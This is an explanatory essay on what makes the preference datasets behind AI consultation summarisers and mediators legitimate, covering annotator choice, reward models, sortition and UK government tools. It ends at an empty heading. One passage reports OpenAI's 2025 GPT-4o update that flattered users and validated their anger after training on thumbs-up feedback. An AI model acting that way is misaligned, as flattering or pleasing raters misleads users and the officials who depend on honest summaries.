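# What Makes a Preference Dataset Legitimate for Training AI That Aids Collective Decisions

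## How people's preferences train tools that report public opinion

A preference dataset records people's choices, rankings or ratings of texts, and developers use it to train or test an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The best-known chatbots were all trained partly on such data. Researchers, and lately governments, have also built AI tools that condense what members of the public write about a policy into a shorter text, such as a list of themes or a statement that a whole group might endorse. Most of these tools were developed using a preference dataset at some stage, and it helps determine what the shorter text looks like. If a council or ministry then relies on that text, the people whose preferences were recorded have had some part in a decision that binds others.

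Tools that report public opinion can gather it in several ways. In a public consultation, a government body publishes a proposal and anyone may reply. On Polis, an online platform, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across the groups. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery, usually balanced to match the population on characteristics such as age and sex, study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Researchers have proposed uses for language models (AI models that write text) in all three. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of eleven possible uses in citizens' assemblies, from setting the agenda to drafting consensus statements. It also cites researchers who think language models could cluster and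 summarise what people write on Polis, but who worry about misrepresentation and about how much power to interpret those contributions would be concentrated in one place.

### One record, and what becomes of it

Suppose a town asks its residents whether to keep the bus lane on Mill Road. Forty reply. Twenty-six want to keep it and fourteen want it gone, among them six shopkeepers who can no longer get deliveries to the door. A developer has a language model write two summaries of the replies, called candidates, and pays someone to read the replies and pick the better summary. That person is an annotator. The resulting record might look like this:

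| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the town keep the bus lane on Mill Road? |
| Candidate A | Most residents want to keep the bus lane, mainly because buses now run on time. A minority want it removed. |
| Candidate B | Residents are divided over the bus lane. Many value the quicker buses, while shopkeepers find deliveries harder and ask for loading hours in the morning. |
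| Choice of annotator 17 | B |

Candidate A gets the balance of numbers right and loses the shopkeepers. Candidate B keeps the shopkeepers and blurs 26 against 14 into "divided". Annotator 17 may have picked B for its detail, or because it is longer and looks more thorough, or because annotator 17 runs a shop. The developer keeps the letter B. (Some datasets also hold ratings on a scale, or written reasons.)

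One choice has almost no effect, so the developer collects thousands and uses them to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a question, the replies and one summary, and outputs a score. Training adjusts it, usually using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, until the summaries annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score a summary no annotator has seen, such as one of a consultation about a swimming pool in another county. If most annotators chose as annotator 17 did, a summary containing "residents are divided" may well score highly there too, even if residents are not very divided.

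Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model must generalize to new texts, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population. More data and better engineering help with the first two, but whether a few hundred annotators can represent a town depends on who they were.

The developer can now use the reward model to train the model that writes summaries. The writing model drafts a summary, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely, with a penalty that keeps the writing model from changing too much. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer can also use the reward model without changing the writing model, by generating a batch of drafts and showing the user the one with the highest score. Some methods skip the reward model and train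 the writing model directly on the comparisons, but the result depends just as much on the annotators.

The closest real counterpart to the Mill Road record is the dataset released with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model on human comparisons like these and used it to train a summariser. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Preference data also pass on tastes that nobody set out to teach. For the larger of the models trained with the reward model, differences in length explained about a third of its lead over imitation.

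Stiennon and colleagues openly reported that they trained their annotators, hired through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, to agree with the researchers, and kept checking that they did. The annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This seems sensible for summaries of a single Reddit post, since a summary can be checked against what the post said. If the same procedure were used for Mill Road, the developer would decide whether 26 to 14 counts as "most" or as "divided", and would train the annotators to see it that way.

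### Summarisers, mediators and judges

Tools that summarise consultation responses are the furthest along in actual use. The UK government says its tool, Consult, generates a long list of themes from the responses, which the policy team edits, adds to or cuts, and then assigns the agreed themes to every response. According to the government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the result. In the same release, the government credits Consult with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. The government says Consult has been used on 38 live consultations in ten departments so far, and plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

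Local councils in England have tried a similar tool, PlanAI, on their development plans. In *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) describes the output as an impartial account of all responses, without any weighting of views. According to the same post, some of the tool's reports at first did not distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had, and the model's settings needed adjusting. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description, because choosing how much prominence to give a number is a kind of weighting, and candidates A and B differ in exactly that choice.

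An AI mediator takes in the opinions of a group and writes a statement that its members might endorse. Even a faithful summary of their opinions might not win that endorsement. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early mediator built at the AI company DeepMind. British participants in groups of four or five wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, then rated draft statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality. The researchers turned the agreement ratings into comparisons and used them to train a reward model that predicts which of two statements a person would prefer, based on that person's written opinion. The mediator writes sixteen drafts, predicts each member's agreement with each one, combines the predictions and shows the group the draft with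 the highest combined score. DeepMind's later Habermas Machine follows the same broad plan.

In one of their examples, two of three participants thought speed limits were mostly fine, and the other wanted them lowered, citing pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The mediator's statement described current limits as appropriate, called for stricter enforcement near schools, and proposed educating people about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. It addressed the dissenter's concerns about fuel and pollution only through education. People could disagree about whether that is a fair compromise, but a reward model trained on other ratings might have favoured another draft, or even another kind of text. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) takes "common ground" to mean what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing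 it, and suggests that a mediator could equally report what the group agrees on and what still divides it.

Developers can't ask thousands of contributors to rate every draft summary, so they use models as automated judges to score what the other tools write. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents a judge trained on human ratings from the DeliberationBank dataset. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, the judge estimates how well the summary represents that opinion and how informative, neutral and fit for policy use the summary is. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with about 0.20 for the best general chatbot tested. The judge still fails to predict much of the variation in human ratings.

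Some official accuracy figures already depend on the judgments of language models. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's summariser found around 75% of the themes that human analysts had found, and a language model decided which themes matched.

### The preferences a prompted chatbot brings along

A government can do all this without collecting any preference data. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record that Britain's science and technology department published in May 2025, describes the tool as a chain of prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no further training. The transport department's tool runs on Google's Gemini models. It still matters who the annotators were for such tools, because the company that made the underlying model has already chosen them.

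OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains GPT-4o with a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and that the mix shapes the model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes made at the same time, this produced a model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

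The episode concerned the model in ChatGPT, and there is no sign that it affected a consultation. But a department that builds on a commercial chatbot inherits the effects of choices like this one, and usually can't find out who gave the feedback. DSIT acknowledges that proprietary models may have biases from their training data and that Consult could reflect or amplify them. The Department for Transport explains that language models learn from vast amounts of data and are then fine-tuned, with human feedback as one of several techniques, and warns that they can reflect the prejudices of the people who produced the data. It checked its own tool and found no evidence of systematic differences in accuracy between the demographic groups it could observe. That is reassuring about whether the tool assigns the right themes to people's responses, but it doesn't show how a chatbot would word a summary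 of Mill Road.

A tool whose model has been trained specially for it may still inherit any preferences in a general model, because bespoke models commonly start from one. According to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), the University of Liverpool trained PlanAI's model on fifteen years of Cambridge's consultation data. Old consultations can teach a model the vocabulary of planning, but they are not comparisons between summaries.

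### Training data and the opinions of the day

A tool's contributors are the people whose opinions it summarises or combines when it is in use. On Mill Road they are the forty residents. Their replies are separate from the preference dataset, which existed before the town consulted anyone, but both affect the summary. Different annotators might have led the tool to describe the same forty replies with "most" instead of "divided", and if no shopkeepers had replied, the summary would omit the loading hours even with the same annotators.

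In a study by Bakker and colleagues, participants preferred the trained mediator's statements to those of merely prompted models more than 70% of the time. The trained mediator also clearly beat a version that had learned from highly rated statements but did not use the reward model to select the final one. The ratings therefore improved the statements, though the experiment does not show what effect ratings from different people would have had. When the researchers generated a statement after silently leaving out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent from it.

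*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) imagines a city council that uses a language model to summarise comments about a development. If the model learned to summarise from news articles and government reports, it may misread or overlook less formal comments, and the summary will lean towards people who write like officials. This example is hypothetical, but *When Models Disagree* (2026) argues from work on public comments that changing the model or the wording of the prompt shifts the labels much as changing the human labeller would.

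Care in choosing the people whose opinions a tool reports does not make up for neglect in choosing the annotators whose preferences train it, or the other way round. Consultation respondents select themselves, as the Department for Transport notes, so the share of responses that mention a theme is not the share of the public that holds the view, and better annotators will not change that. A citizens' assembly chosen by a faultless lottery can still end up with a skewed report if the summariser's reward model is skewed.

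### Who is involved

Besides annotators and contributors, the process involves the officials who read the output and the people whom the decision binds. In the Mill Road case, the annotators might be freelancers who have never visited the town. The official is a transport officer who has a summary and perhaps no time to read the forty replies. The decision binds everyone who drives, cycles, trades or waits for a bus on Mill Road.

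The groups can overlap. In the experiment by Bakker and colleagues, the same people wrote the opinions and rated the statements, while the Reddit annotators judged posts by strangers. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, distinguishes direct users who supply preference data from affected parties, system designers and society at large, and warns that analyzing only direct users can miss harm to affected parties. For tools that report public opinion, "direct users" is too broad because it covers both the resident who comments on a bus lane and the freelancer who once compared two summaries, and they have very different claims to influence.

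Contributors can sometimes check how AI summarises their comments. MHCLG reports that a tool in Greater Cambridge summarises each comment as a resident submits it and lets the resident amend the summary before submitting. MHCLG also reports that when planners there let people opt out of AI summarising, around 5% did, and officers analysed their responses by hand.

Every government tool described here relies on officials to catch its mistakes, but it is less clear how many they catch. The transport department's tool found about 75% of the themes that analysts identified independently. In live use, officials saw the tool's themes first and then corrected them, and the tool had found 90% of the themes on the final list. This gap would be expected if people who start from a machine's list tend to stay close to it, but it is weak evidence because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

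The people bound by the decision may have no part in the process. Drivers from the next town, for example, will pay the fines on Mill Road without having heard of the consultation. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that people with a stake in an AI system are typically not its annotators, but may have views on which labels to use, how to collect them and which sources to trust. They argue that a labelled dataset is legitimate only if the procedure for making it takes those views into account.

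## What legitimacy asks of a dataset

Calling a procedure legitimate can mean that the people subject to it accept it, or that they have good reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the first sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if people believed in it. Philosophers more often ask whether power is justified, so a popular regime can still be illegitimate. If the council keeps the bus lane on Mill Road after reading an AI summary, a survey could show whether the six shopkeepers accept the process. Someone would have to examine how the summary was produced to find out whether they have good reason to accept it.

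Acceptance is easier to measure, but it can mislead. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) asked 181 online workers in the United States to vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then told each of them that the decision had gone against their vote. Just under half also explored a chart that placed other participants by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the policy, and included recordings of them talking about their lives. The chart raised trust in the outcome by about 0.7 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed by an AI beforehand, and by much less among people who had.

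The researchers had chosen who appeared in the chart so that average support would match the result they had fixed in advance. Supporters of the $30 wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant wondered whether the percentages were real, but hearing their own recording reassured them. This is a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it also means a good display can raise trust in an outcome that wasn't decided by votes.

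AI tools may be especially prone to this. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra worries that people who see an AI mediator as neutral will examine its statements less critically. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) add that people stop questioning systems they use every day, and that companies often keep secret how those systems work. Stone and Mittelstadt still think public acceptance is worth tracking, because organisations that lose it come under pressure to change.

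Political scientists use "losers' consent" to mean the willingness of people who lose a vote to go along with the result. The 2005 book *Losers' Consent* compared winners and losers in 33 old and new democracies, according to a project page of the same name from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026) write in *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* that losers' consent involves accepting the result, recognising the winners' right to carry out their policies, and abiding by those policies. They argue that many studies confuse it with satisfaction. Across 35 elections, losers were noticeably less satisfied with democracy than winners, but the two groups differed little in their support for democratic norms such as protecting minority rights.

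So the shopkeepers can be furious about the bus lane and still consent in this sense, if the council can give them a good reason to. It can show them a count of 26 to 14, which they can check. It would have a harder time justifying a summary that described residents as "divided", or left out the loading hours, on the grounds that strangers once preferred summaries of that kind.

### From the dataset to the decision

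The argument for holding a preference dataset to a standard of legitimacy goes as follows:

1. The tool affects which options officials see.
2. Where people disagree, the tool's output depends partly on judgements it has learned from a preference dataset.
3. Whoever supplies those judgements therefore has some influence over the decision.
4. Influence over a binding decision must be justifiable to the people it binds.
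5. So the dataset must meet standards beyond accuracy.

There is good evidence that tools affect what officials see. In a large online consultation nobody can vote on every proposal, so platforms such as Polis and Remesh use software to fill in the missing votes. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for this on four consultations with around 90,000 participants and a million votes. Methods that predicted individual votes about equally well differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of opinion. In one illustration, a method gets 75% of the missing votes right but lowers a proposal's approval from 80% to 40%. An official looking for popular proposals would probably overlook that one.

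The bar for legitimacy is lower when officials still make the decision, because an official who knows the area, has time to check the summary and feels free to overrule it leaves less influence for anyone else. On Mill Road, a conscientious transport officer can read forty letters in an afternoon. When there are 50,000 responses and the officer has no practical way of learning what they contain except the summary, the officer's role lowers the bar much less. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about COMPAS, software that American judges used to assess defendants before trial. The judges decided whom to detain, but the company behind the software gained some influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state.

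A different objection grants that the tool has learned judgements, but imagines that they are perfect. If a model could predict exactly what every resident would endorse, it would seem to add no influence of its own. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a group has no single will waiting to be predicted. They borrow an example from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, which is easy to move to Mill Road. Seven residents rank three options:

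| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Keep the lane | Rush hour only | Remove it |
| Two | Rush hour only | Remove it | Keep the lane |
| One | Remove it | Rush hour only | Keep the lane |

Keeping the lane has the most first choices, with four. But if each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, "rush hour only" wins nine points to eight. Even with a perfect prediction of all seven rankings, we would still need a rule for combining them. Revel and Pénigaud add that how people are asked changes what they prefer. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answerable to their neighbours, and the two can give different results, neither of which is obviously the real will of the people.

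The perfect predictor does better when anyone can check the answer. If the tool only reports how many replies mention deliveries, it hardly matters whose taste trained the model, as long as the count is correct. The argument applies to the part of the output that involves judgement, and for some tools that part may be small.

Annotators' judgements seem to carry influence, but the developer mostly controls it. Annotator 17 picked one summary over another and barely moved the reward model. Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect other people's interests. By that definition annotator 17 has no power, while the developer, who chooses the annotators, writes their instructions and decides whose answers to keep, has a good deal. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing against aligning AI simply to what people prefer, describes "aggregate preference"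 as whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to cover.

This influence must be justified to the people bound by the decision. Many theories of legitimacy start from the idea that people are free and equal, so nobody may rule others without a justification those others could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Cristina Lafont's version, in which citizens are people to whom political decisions must be justified, and not only sources of information for reaching the correct answer. A tool can extract the shopkeepers' opinions efficiently without giving them a reason to accept the result.

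Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of legitimacy. Individual consent works only where people can reasonably go without the service, and a shopkeeper can't opt out of the road outside the shop. "Public reason", which appeals only to considerations that no reasonable person would reject, may settle questions about basic rights but is too general to settle whether to describe a 26 to 14 split as "most" or "divided". They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which would give the people affected equal influence over how a system works, but they admit that applying it to particular cases needs more work.

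The most fundamental objection to calling a dataset legitimate is that legitimacy belongs to procedures, and a dataset is only an instrument. One view of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pure proceduralism, holds that democratic decisions are legitimate as long as they result from a suitable democratic process. David Estlund, a critic of versions that rest on fairness, points out that flipping a coin is also fair. The example shows how an instrument such as a dataset can matter. If a council broke a tie by flipping a coin, the coin would have no legitimacy of its own, but a weighted coin would undermine the procedure.

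A "legitimate dataset" is therefore shorthand for a dataset that a legitimate procedure can rely on for a particular purpose. Officials do not need new authority for every new tool. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing powers can remain legitimate, but ask for new justification where automation creates a new relation of power, for example because an outside firm now makes policy choices. A spreadsheet that adds up replies does not create such a relation, but a summariser that has learned when to write "divided" may well do so.

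This argument shows that accuracy is not enough for some uses, but not what else is required. Considering datasets that have one virtue but lack others helps answer that question.

### An accurate dataset, a representative one and a lawful one

Suppose a developer trains a summariser only on comparisons made by members of the governing party. When researchers test it on a cross-section of residents, it predicts very well which summaries they will consider fair. What objection could someone still have to the dataset?

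Stone and Mittelstadt would answer that being competent to do something doesn't give someone the right to do it. Someone who invests well and cares about a friend could manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but still has no right to take it over. Opposition voters who lose a planning decision can likewise object that their rivals taught the tool what a fair summary looks like, even if the summary was fair this time. They also have a practical reason to object, because accuracy on last year's topics doesn't guarantee accuracy on next year's, and if the tool drifts, it is likely to drift towards the views of the people who trained it.

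The example is odd, though, because the researchers had to collect judgements from all kinds of residents to establish that the model is accurate for all of them. If they have those judgements, they could train on them, or at least use them to decide whether to deploy the tool. Much of the reassurance would then come from the test data. If "accurate" only means that the model predicts party members well, the opposition learns nothing from the claim. The same dataset would be unobjectionable if the party used it to summarise its members' views on its own rules, because those rules bind the people who supplied the judgements.

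Now suppose the developer recruits a sample that matches the country on age, sex, region and education, and tells participants that the study is about good grammar, but uses their choices to train a tool that summarises consultations on housing. The dataset is representative in only one of several senses of the word, that of matching the population on those four characteristics. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which proposes choosing annotators by a lottery with quotas, acknowledges that demographic representativeness does not fully capture democratic legitimacy, because quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

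Deception adds a separate problem. It wrongs the annotators, because they never gave informed consent and some might have refused. It also undermines the developer's claim that a cross-section of the public judged the summaries to be fair, since the annotators were judging grammar. A lie about something else, such as who was paying for the study, would still wrong the annotators, but their choices might still be good evidence of what people consider fair.

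That would probably not make every use of the dataset wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that the apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate but that enforcing its law against murder was still justified. If a flood were approaching and the only tool able to sort calls for help had been trained on the deceptively gathered dataset, a council should presumably use it. The complaint about how the developer obtained the data would still stand, and the council would have no excuse for keeping the tool after the emergency.

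The third dataset is the most realistic. A company hires forty contractors, pays them properly, explains what it will do with their choices and gets their written agreement. It breaks no law. Developers have long collected preference data, including the Reddit comparisons, in much this way.

The contractors have agreed to the use of their choices, but they can't agree on behalf of the residents of Mill Road, who have agreed to nothing. Legality gives the residents little reason to think that forty strangers should decide how to describe their disagreement. It may still lead them to accept the summary, since Weber counted trust in lawful rules among the main sources of belief in a regime's legitimacy.

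A dataset built from the judgements of forty contractors might still be legitimate if the elected council debated and published rules for summaries, such as always giving the numbers and always reporting any practical harm that a resident describes. The contractors would then only judge which candidate summary follows the rules better. Residents who disliked the rules would know whom to blame and could vote them out. The contractors would be no more representative than before, but people whom residents have authorised would make the important judgements. This suggests that recruiting a cross-section of the public may not be the only way to make a dataset legitimate.

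A tool trained on a dataset that passed all these tests could still write bad summaries. *Position* notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, and it separates the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. An honestly drawn sample of the public might consistently prefer summaries that leave out an unpopular group. A developer therefore has to check for accuracy and fairness as well as legitimacy.

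### Informing a decision and making one

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, distinguish uses of language models that inform democratic politics from uses that settle disputes. They are happy for governments to use models to summarise consultation responses, provided the summaries do not lose too much, lean politically or invent things. They also welcome models in what they call the informal public sphere, where citizens talk, argue and look for information. There, models could moderate discussions, translate, or help people navigate government websites.

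Lazar and Manuali reject using a model to choose between competing interests. People who lose a majority vote can see exactly how they lost, but they cannot reproduce or inspect a model's selection of a statement their side opposed. Lazar and Manuali are also unimpressed by high approval in experiments. In one project they discuss, 84% of participants said that a statement assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". They suspect that people would be choosier if the statement were going to become law, and that some popular statements are just vague enough to hide a disagreement.

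Their examples of models inventing content or struggling with long documents come from 2024 and earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. But their case for holding software to a higher standard than human analysts does not depend on those failures. Human analysts can be held accountable for their mistakes, and the biases of many analysts may cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias everywhere. The same concern applies to preference data. If every central department in Britain uses Consult, as the government plans, one set of annotators could affect how every department describes public opinion.

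Revel and Pénigaud are more optimistic about AI that looks for common ground. They imagine "AI Reflectors", which would question people privately to help them think through an issue, then summarise where they agree and why they differ. These summaries could reveal agreement that party politics hides. But because a group has no single will to discover, Revel and Pénigaud want people to treat the results as suggested directions, never as binding.

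Their reasons overlap with those of Lazar and Manuali. Everyone can understand one person, one vote, but few people could follow how a model weighed their words. A model also can't take responsibility for a decision. And if people deferred to a system because it was supposedly wiser than they are, nobody would be in a position to say it was wrong. They also fear that leaders might consult the tool only to justify what they had already decided.

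| Use | Lazar and Manuali | Revel and Pénigaud |
|---|---|---|
| Helping citizens explore opinion | Accept | Accept |
| Summarising responses for officials | Accept, if accurate and politically neutral | Accept as one source, never as the sole basis for a policy |
| Writing statements a group might endorse | Doubt that it helps much, and reject it as a way to settle disputes | Accept for finding common ground |
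| Making a binding decision | Reject | Reject |

In practice it is hard to tell when a summary is only informing a decision. Lazar and Manuali themselves remark that summarisation, taken to the limit, is a decision procedure, because it turns many views into one output. If the council adopts whatever the summary presents as the majority view, year after year, the summary is close to binding even if it is labelled advisory. A better test than the label would be how often officials depart from the tool's output, and whether they have read enough of the replies to know when they should.

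It makes sense for the standard to rise with the stakes. Stone and Mittelstadt think individual consent may be enough for low-risk systems but not for more consequential ones, and Lazar and Manuali care much more about equality and authorisation when the state might use force than when people are choosing how a chatbot should talk. If a resident uses a tool to see what the neighbours think about the bus lane, judgements from forty contractors are enough, as long as the resident can find out where they came from. If the council reads the same summary before it votes, residents could also reasonably expect that no single faction supplied the judgements, that nobody tricked the annotators, and that a named official will answer for the rules the annotators followed. If the tool drew up the shortlist of options, the losing side should also be able to challenge the dataset before the decision takes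 effect.

A sliding standard has two difficulties. One is that a dataset may be reused for something more serious than its original purpose. A developer may collect comparisons for a harmless website that summarises local gossip, and a ministry may later buy the model trained on them to analyse responses on prison policy. So whoever puts the tool to a more serious use has to judge the dataset again, even if the developer judged it when collecting it.

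The other is cost. If the standard is so high that councils give up on these tools, the replies may be read by one tired official with a deadline, and nobody has examined that official's preferences either. It is therefore fairer to compare AI summaries with the analysis that residents would otherwise get. This is a reason to demand less of the dataset where a human can easily check the output, and to spend the money on annotators for outputs that no one can easily check.

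For binding decisions, though, improving the dataset eventually stops helping. Lazar and Manuali, like Revel and Pénigaud, object that people on the losing side can't check how a model reached its result and that the model can't be held accountable for it. Both objections would hold even if every adult in the country had annotated the data.

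## Who is asked, and on whose behalf

No developer can ask everyone, so someone has to choose the annotators, and whoever does usually calls them representative. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace that word through more than a century of statistics and politics and conclude that it "can rarely stand alone". The word has at least four meanings that matter here, and a preference dataset can satisfy one while failing the others.

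### What "representative" can mean

In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer told the International Statistical Institute that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of a whole population. By that standard, if a fifth of adults are over 65, a fifth of a preference dataset's annotators should be too. But a sample can only be made to match on characteristics that somebody thought to check. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to set up a congress to represent all humanity, but can't settle whether one member stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards.

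With a random draw, nobody has to choose which characteristics the sample should match. If everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, the sample will match the population on average in every characteristic, although any single draw may be lopsided. In a 1934 paper that did much to establish random sampling, Jerzy Neyman used "representative" to describe the method of drawing a sample, not the sample itself.

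People also use the word to mean coverage, where the sample includes some of every kind of person whose view might differ. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, notes that organisers of citizens' assemblies balance their lotteries partly for coverage, because a group is thought to reason better when its members start with different perspectives. Coverage is especially useful for training a model, which needs enough examples from a group to learn what that group prefers. A perfectly proportional sample of 1,000 annotators would contain only ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population.

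Finally, a representative can be someone with the authority to speak for others, such as a member of parliament. Resembling people doesn't give someone that authority. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, but it took a referendum in 2018 to change the constitution. Annotators have even less authority than assembly members, since they usually don't know what decisions their choices will affect.

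Chasalow and Levy describe a case in which these meanings diverged. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked its readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method and valued its volunteers because they were *unlike* other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms, which made them examples of farmers rather than spokesmen for their towns. The department later turned to random samples.

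Developers face the same choice. Stiennon and colleagues trained their annotators to agree with the researchers, so the annotators' job, like the crop reporters', was to judge well. A cross-section of the public would show how the public judges summaries, whether or not it judges them well. I don't think a developer who relies on annotators trained to agree with researchers should claim that they represent the public.

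### Residents, voters or everyone affected

A sample also has to represent a particular population. For the Mill Road bus lane, that could be the town's residents, the voters who elect the council, or everyone the lane affects, including drivers from the next town.

Voters are an attractive choice because the council answers to them, but it is easy to define "voter" too narrowly. According to Chasalow and Levy, early Gallup polls probably included too few Black Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because these groups didn't fit the pollsters' idea of what a likely voter should be. A developer who wants "engaged citizens" to judge summaries could make the same mistake without noticing.

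Citizens' assemblies more often aim to represent residents. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes assemblies to decide how organisations may use people's data, describes an assembly as a "mini" version of its jurisdiction. Defining the population by jurisdiction lets an organiser find out who is missing, because a jurisdiction has a border and usually a census.

The argument for asking everyone affected is that people should have a say in what is done to them. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández applies this principle to the design of the tools themselves, arguing that they should reflect the needs of the groups they affect, whether or not those groups use them. The principle can require asking very large populations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore calls for an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity, because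 the development of advanced AI affects everyone.

A preference dataset poses a further problem because the people affected change with every decision. A developer collects the comparisons once, and a government may then use the tool for a review of the water industry, a prison policy and a bus lane. No single sample can accurately represent the people affected by all three. For a national tool, the best default seems to be a sample of the whole country's residents, as long as the developer recruits enough people from each group to check that the tool works for them. When a decision falls mainly on one group, such as pensioners or prisoners, the department should check the results for that group before relying on the tool, because a good national average could hide poor results for them.

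### Platform workers and lotteries

The easy way to find annotators is through an online platform where people do small tasks for pay. This gives a convenience sample fairly cheaply. Bakker and colleagues paid their participants an average of £15 an hour, and the whole study of 3,211 people cost about £46,000. But people who aren't on the platform can't take part, and they may differ from those who are in ways that no questionnaire covers.

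Sortition takes more work. As *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) explains, organisers first post invitations to a large number of randomly chosen people, then select the members from those who volunteer. For a national assembly in Germany, they must also choose the municipalities, in 42 separate draws, one for each combination of federal state and municipality size. Assemblies usually have roughly 30 to 200 members, according to *From Clicks to Consensus*.

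The second stage normally has quotas, which make the panel more representative of the population but tend to make volunteers' chances of selection less equal. Suppose ten people, two of them over 65, volunteer for a panel of two that must have one member over 65 and one younger. There are 16 possible panels. If the organiser picks one at random, each older volunteer has a 1 in 2 chance of a seat and each younger volunteer has a 1 in 8 chance. With many quotas at once, organisers use software to manage this trade-off. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), such software assigns a probability to every panel that meets the quotas, and a lottery then picks one panel using those probabilities.

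Neither stage removes self-selection, because people can decline the invitation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, and sceptics of AI were especially unwilling. A panel for an AI tool could therefore match the country on age, sex and region and still be missing the people most likely to object to the tool.

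### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is the best test so far of whether the choice of annotators matters, because its developers trained it on a convenience sample and later tried it on people chosen by sortition. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A group, typically of five, goes through these steps for each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

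1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. As in DeepMind's earlier mediator, a generative model drafts sixteen group statements, and a reward model predicts from each person's opinion how much they would favour each draft. For five people that makes 80 predictions, which give a predicted ranking for each person.
3. A simulated election combines the five rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
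4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and a real election decides which one goes forward.
5. The participants write critiques of it, again in private, and the system uses them to draft and select revised statements.
6. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

All this takes about fifteen minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

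The preference dataset affects both models, because the researchers trained the generative model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the reward model on how those participants had ranked statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the predicted rankings and the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. If the reward model predicts someone's ranking incorrectly, that person has in effect cast the wrong vote in the simulated election.

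The training data came from 2,473 people according to Tessler and colleagues, and from 2,110 according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* Both describe a convenience sample of people in the UK from a crowdsourcing platform. The latter adds that the sample's demographics were reasonably close to the country's, except that it had too few people over 65.

### What the experiments found

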